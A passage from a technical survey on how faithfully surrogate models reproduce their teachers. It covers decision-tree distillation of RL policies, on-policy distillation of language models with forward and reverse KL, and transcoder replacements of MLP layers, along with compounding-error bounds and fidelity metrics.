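*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree plays poorly when no tree can approximate the teacher well. Garrido-Merchán calculates how quickly the required number of rules can grow. Suppose a teacher switches actions at a slanted boundary that depends on all d features of the state, while each rule can only compare single features with thresholds. Dividing each feature into B intervals reduces disagreement with the teacher in proportion to 1/B but can require on the order of $B^{d-1}$ rules. Halving the disagreement could therefore take eight times as many rules in Cart Pole, which has four features, and 128 times as many in a task with eight features.

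Better features can help more than extra rules. In DoorKey, Garrido-Merchán fitted nine rules about relations between objects, such as the direction of the key, on an 8-by-8 grid. The rules also worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids. Trees that used absolute coordinates did as well as the rules on the 8-by-8 grid but earned no reward on the other two.

A larger surrogate doesn't always match its teacher's actions more often. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), a tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as its teacher in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 much larger trees did so in 63.3%.

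### When the teacher's answers are a poor guide

DAgger relies on the teacher to choose good actions in any state the surrogate reaches. The planner in Super Mario Bros. could do this because it could simulate the consequences of its actions from any position. A trained network may choose bad actions in states it rarely encountered in training. Green and Sheppard gave this explanation for the failures of surrogates whose teachers were less robust. VIPER adds a further risk because it also uses the network's Q-values in those states to weight the surrogate's training examples.

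Such answers still accurately record what the teacher would do, but if the teacher couldn't recover from a state either, copying its actions there uses up part of a small tree without helping the surrogate recover. One could let the teacher play on from a sample of the surrogate's states and give less weight to the states where the teacher fails. Ross and colleagues' option of letting the teacher choose some of the actions in early rounds also helps, because the data then contain fewer states that only a very bad surrogate would reach.

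### Playing better while resembling the teacher less

Garrido-Merchán's method goes furthest in optimizing for return. It extracts rules from an agent, then edits them and keeps every edit that raises the return. The edited rules outperformed the agents in all 15 runs where the agents had a limited training budget. This serves the first of Bewley's two aims, building a transparent agent, but makes the method less suited to the second, interpreting an existing one.

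DAgger and VIPER both produce one candidate surrogate per round. Choosing the one with the highest return favors candidates that improve on the teacher. To reproduce the teacher, one should instead choose by the measurements in the previous section, such as agreement in the states each policy visits and the distance between paired episodes.

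## Does the same gap appear in surrogates of language models?

Researchers fit two kinds of surrogate to language models. In distillation, a second model, usually smaller, learns to write like the original. In the other kind, a simpler component replaces part of the network's internal computation so that people can interpret it. Both kinds can closely match recorded outputs yet go wrong when they run on their own outputs, but recent experiments have given conflicting results about how much this matters for distilled models.

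### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treat such a model as a policy. The state is the prompt x plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text, so the probability of a whole answer y is

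$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{n}\pi(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})$$

This is the trajectory formula from the first section without the terms for the environment's response.

The simplest way to distill a model is behavior cloning. The teacher writes answers, and the surrogate learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding tokens. In use, however, the surrogate continues its own text. If it makes an arithmetic slip in the third line of a calculation, it must write the fourth line after a mistake that the teacher rarely makes. Researchers call this form of distribution shift "exposure bias."

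The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the quadratic bound on compounding error to this case and warns that answers often run to thousands of tokens. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a bound that grows quadratically with length for the total variation distance between the teacher's and the surrogate's whole texts. That bound is loose, because the argument used earlier for the chance of leaving the teacher's path shows that this distance can grow at most linearly, although the expected number of bad tokens can grow quadratically.

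Diffusion language models start from a row of masked positions and fill in several at once. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) constructs an extreme example of the gap in these models, in which every valid text consists entirely of the letter a or entirely of the letter b. The training examples are valid texts with some positions masked, so they never mix the two letters, and the surrogate can match the teacher perfectly on all of them. But when the surrogate writes from a fully masked row, it chooses each letter separately with even odds. If the row has 20 positions and each has a one-half chance of being filled in the first step, the letters chosen in that step all match less than 1% of the time. Models that write one token at a time don't have this particular problem.

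Errors can also matter less in text than in Cart Pole, because many wordings are equally good and a model can correct an error a few lines later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a 2019 argument by He and colleagues that exposure bias may not be critical.

### Scoring the surrogate's own text

In on-policy distillation, the surrogate writes an answer and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. Training then moves the surrogate's probabilities toward the teacher's. With $L_y$ tokens in the answer and D a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the loss is

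$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{L_y}\sum_{n=1}^{L_y}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

The method adapts DAgger to text.

Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with T5 models, using a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and surrogates that were 4 to 38 times smaller. All the surrogates had already learned the task by ordinary training, because the teacher's feedback is useful only on text of reasonable quality. On-policy distillation then improved them 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. For summarization, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without any human-written summaries, beat standard distillation on the full dataset. These gains are in task scores, which don't measure how closely the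 surrogates reproduced the teacher's text.

The loss treats the surrogate's text as fixed, so it doesn't penalize a token for causing errors later in the text. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers accept this. Crediting each token with everything that follows would better match the distribution of whole texts, but the worst-case variance of the training signal would grow with the fourth power of the text's length instead of the square.

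### Forward and reverse divergence

A surrogate too small to match the teacher's probabilities has to compromise, and the choice of D determines how. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over the teacher's probabilities p, and the reverse divergence averages over the surrogate's probabilities q:

$$\text{forward}=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\qquad\qquad\text{reverse}=\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

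Suppose the text so far is "The coin landed", only three tokens can follow, and the surrogate can produce only one of two sets of probabilities.

| | "heads" | "tails" | "purple" | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Broad surrogate | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow surrogate | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward divergence favors the broad surrogate because it heavily penalizes a low probability for "tails", which the teacher often writes, but only lightly penalizes the nonsense that the broad surrogate writes 30% of the time. Reverse divergence favors the narrow surrogate, which almost always writes something sensible but rarely gives one of the teacher's two answers. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse divergence puts little direct pressure on a surrogate to learn kinds of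 answer that it never produces.

The divergence and whose text to train on can be chosen separately, and Agarwal and colleagues tried several combinations. Moving from forward toward reverse divergence made the surrogates' summaries less varied but often better, especially when sampling was more random. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also finds that reverse divergence reduces diversity, and that training is unstable at tokens where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. A surrogate can therefore score well without reproducing the range of text its teacher would write.

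### Is training on the teacher's text really worse?

Developers are divided on how to combine several specialized models into one. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 were built with on-policy distillation, while MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on text its teacher models had written. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared the two approaches on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained three specialists from each model by reinforcement learning, then distilled all three back into a copy of the original.

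When Xie and colleagues tuned each method separately, behavior cloning and on-policy distillation reached nearly the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours in one setting and 23.1 times as many in the other. They also repeated four published comparisons that had favored on-policy training. Its advantage shrank in all four when they tuned both methods' learning rates and cloned only the teachers' successful answers. In their own experiments, changing only the learning rate moved the cloned surrogates' validation scores by up to 11.3 percentage points.

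The setting suits behavior cloning because it nearly meets the conditions of Foster and colleagues' guarantee. The surrogate had the same architecture and starting weights as its teachers, and one model could hold all three specialists' skills. For the 8-billion-parameter model, combining the specialists' weights without further training recovered about 99% of their gains. If an answer is marked only right or wrong, its total reward is at most 1, however long it is. The main exception is that the teachers are not deterministic, because language models normally sample their tokens.

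In Xie and colleagues' tests, on-policy distillation recovered less of the teachers' gains when the teacher was larger, while cloning's recovery stayed high, even though a larger teacher should make cloning harder. But cloning did more damage to other skills. Even with teachers of equal size, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on tasks outside the specialists' training by 3.0 points in one setting and 2.0 in the other, while on-policy training changed it by −0.8 and +0.6. Surrogates with similar accuracy on the trained tasks thus behaved differently on other tasks. Cloning only successful answers also raises the surrogate's score but reduces its fidelity, since it removes the teacher's failures from the data.

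### When the teacher has to judge unfamiliar text

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher's probabilities after text that the teacher would not have written. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher may not be able to correct such text reliably. Green and Sheppard suspected that their Cart Pole teachers had the same limitation.

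Fu and colleagues found an example in which the surrogate got stuck repeating itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the teacher also gives it a high probability of appearing again, so the two models' predictions matched at almost every token even though the answer was worthless. The car in a ditch from the section on measurement had the same problem. On mathematics problems, standard on-policy distillation raised the surrogate's average score from 28.2 to 36.4, still far below the teacher's 56.0. Part of the shortfall arose because the two models split the same text into different tokens, which led the teacher to give harmless text a low probability. Excluding the problematic tokens raised the score to 40.7. Comparing probabilities over the teacher's most likely tokens, rather than only the token the surrogate had written, raised it to 41.7.

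*SimpleOPD* (2026) reports a similar problem in training for long texts. One surrogate's scores rose modestly while its answers became much longer, more repetitive and more likely to hit the length limit. A second surrogate degenerated further, and its scores fell.

The teacher also becomes less helpful later in an answer. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher continued answers begun by a 0.6-billion-parameter surrogate. The more the surrogate had written, the less often the teacher reached the right result, until it did hardly better than the surrogate. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% barely improved the surrogate. By the time the surrogate's mathematics score stopped improving, its divergence from the teacher had fallen by only about 20%.

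Some of the improvement may not depend on the teacher. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked whether the teacher's signal raised the probability of correct final answers and lowered that of wrong ones. It did the opposite for 30.6% of answers with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one, whose signal lowered the probability of nearly every answer, right or wrong. Following such a signal can still bring the surrogate closer to the teacher, because the signal is negative whenever the surrogate gives a token a higher probability than the teacher does, even if the answer is right.

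Ding and Zhang next removed the teacher and applied a fixed penalty to the 20% of generated tokens to which the surrogate had assigned the lowest probability. The surrogate improved about as much as it had with the teacher, which is hard to explain as imitation. A version that penalized tokens more where the surrogate was uncertain scored 50.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 35.1% for on-policy distillation. This comparison used a single pair of models, but it means a higher score after distillation is weak evidence that the surrogate has learned the teacher's behavior.

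As with action gaps, the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to its consequences. The teacher may favor "four" over "4", or it may favor a token that avoids a fatal error. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) had surrogates continue from many possible next tokens and counted how often each led to a correct answer. They then checked whether the teacher's signal favored the tokens that did so more often. The size of the divergence at a token was almost unrelated to how useful the signal was, with correlations below 0.05. The signal was more useful in incorrect answers than in correct ones.

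### Replacing part of a network

The second kind of surrogate is meant to explain a single step of computation. A language model consists of layers that each add their output to a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs one of the model's internal vectors from a small number of active features, which people can often interpret. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

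Researchers fit both mainly by minimizing squared error, which weights every direction in the vector equally, even though some directions affect the rest of the network more than others. This creates the same problem as with values and advantages. Suppose a vector has two components, (10, 0.5), and the model writes "yes" if the second is positive and "no" if it is negative. A reconstruction of (10, −0.1) has a squared error of 0.36, or 0.4% of the vector's squared length, but reverses the answer. A reconstruction of (8, 0.5) has a squared error 11 times as large but leaves the answer unchanged.

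Researchers therefore also measure what the replacement does to the model's next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a common form of this measure, the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the vector. The score can overstate the reconstruction's quality because replacing the vector with zeros can raise the loss enormously. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.3 and 10, the reconstruction recovers 96% of the loss, but the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct token still falls by about a quarter. More elaborate tests also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited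 the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders and found two of its measures unreliable and the others noisier than the field assumes.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of later layers as well as its own. The largest version had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases.

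That figure comes from a difficult test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts chosen for a different purpose. Some of the difference may come from how predictable the tokens were, since even a poor reconstruction may not change the model's choice when the original is almost certain of the next token.

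### How errors pass from layer to layer

Researchers normally fit a transcoder to the original model's internal vectors, but when transcoders replace several MLPs, the later ones receive vectors that the earlier ones have distorted. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the effect in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Replacing one MLP with a transcoder trained for that layer alone raised the next-token loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four separate increases would total 0.52 to 0.76, so replacing the MLPs together raised the loss somewhat more than the sum of replacing each alone.

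The results were much worse for transcoders trained together in one setting and used in another. The table gives the increase in loss with all four MLPs replaced. With "original inputs", every transcoder receives the vectors that the unmodified model would produce. With "own inputs", it receives the distorted vectors.

| Trained on | Tested on original inputs | Tested on own inputs |
|---|---|---|
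| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Own inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

An increase of 3 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls to about a twentieth of its former value. Training on the distorted inputs prevents this, much as training on a surrogate's own states helps in control tasks. But Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders to make the model's final output match the original's, whereas the equivalent of DAgger would train each transcoder to copy the original MLP's output on the distorted vector. Matching the final output rewards later transcoders for undoing earlier errors. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that such transcoders learn to compensate for each other rather than to compute what the MLPs compute, which would explain why they fail on undistorted inputs.

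The paper's own method splits the model's original weights into simpler parts and keeps only the parts needed for a given input. It raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. But when an optimizer searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts to switch on or off, the divergence from the original model reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160.

Ameisen and colleagues correct reconstruction errors separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each reconstruction and the true MLP output, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling of the vectors at their original values. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly. They show the corrections in their diagrams as "error nodes", without explaining where they come from.

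This exact match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. Replacing a surrogate's action with the teacher's at every step would likewise keep any surrogate on the teacher's path. A better test is to disturb both models and compare their responses. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function and might therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs.

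### Error across layers is not error over time

In both cases an early error changes later inputs, and accuracy on undisturbed inputs doesn't measure behavior on the changed ones. But a surrogate policy applies the same rule at every step, for as long as the episode lasts, and can return to the same state and repeat its mistake. In a network, each layer computes a different function, and every token passes through a fixed number of layers. The bounds that grow with the horizon T therefore can't be applied to a network by replacing T with the number of layers.

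The closer comparison is with continuous actions, where the outcome depends on whether the system damps or amplifies small errors. Suppose layer l introduces an error of size $e_l$, and each later layer j multiplies a disturbance by at most $g_j$. The error after the last of L layers is then at most

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}e_l\prod_{j=l+1}^{L}g_j$$

An error in the first of 18 layers grows about fivefold if each later layer amplifies it by 10%, and shrinks to about a sixth if each damps it by 10%. Researchers can measure these factors directly, unlike the response of a physical environment, because they have the whole network and can disturb any vector in it.

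When a replacement model writes text, errors accumulate across both layers and tokens, since an error that passes through the layers can change a token, which then becomes part of the next input. If the model always picks its most likely token, agrees with the original on 98.7% of next tokens, and makes independent errors, it would write the same 50 tokens as the original only about half the time. *DifFRACT* (2026) raises the same concern about an image generator that refines each picture in four passes. Small errors can build up across layers within a pass and then across passes, so the study replaces all 32 MLPs and compares the finished images rather than relying on each transcoder's error.
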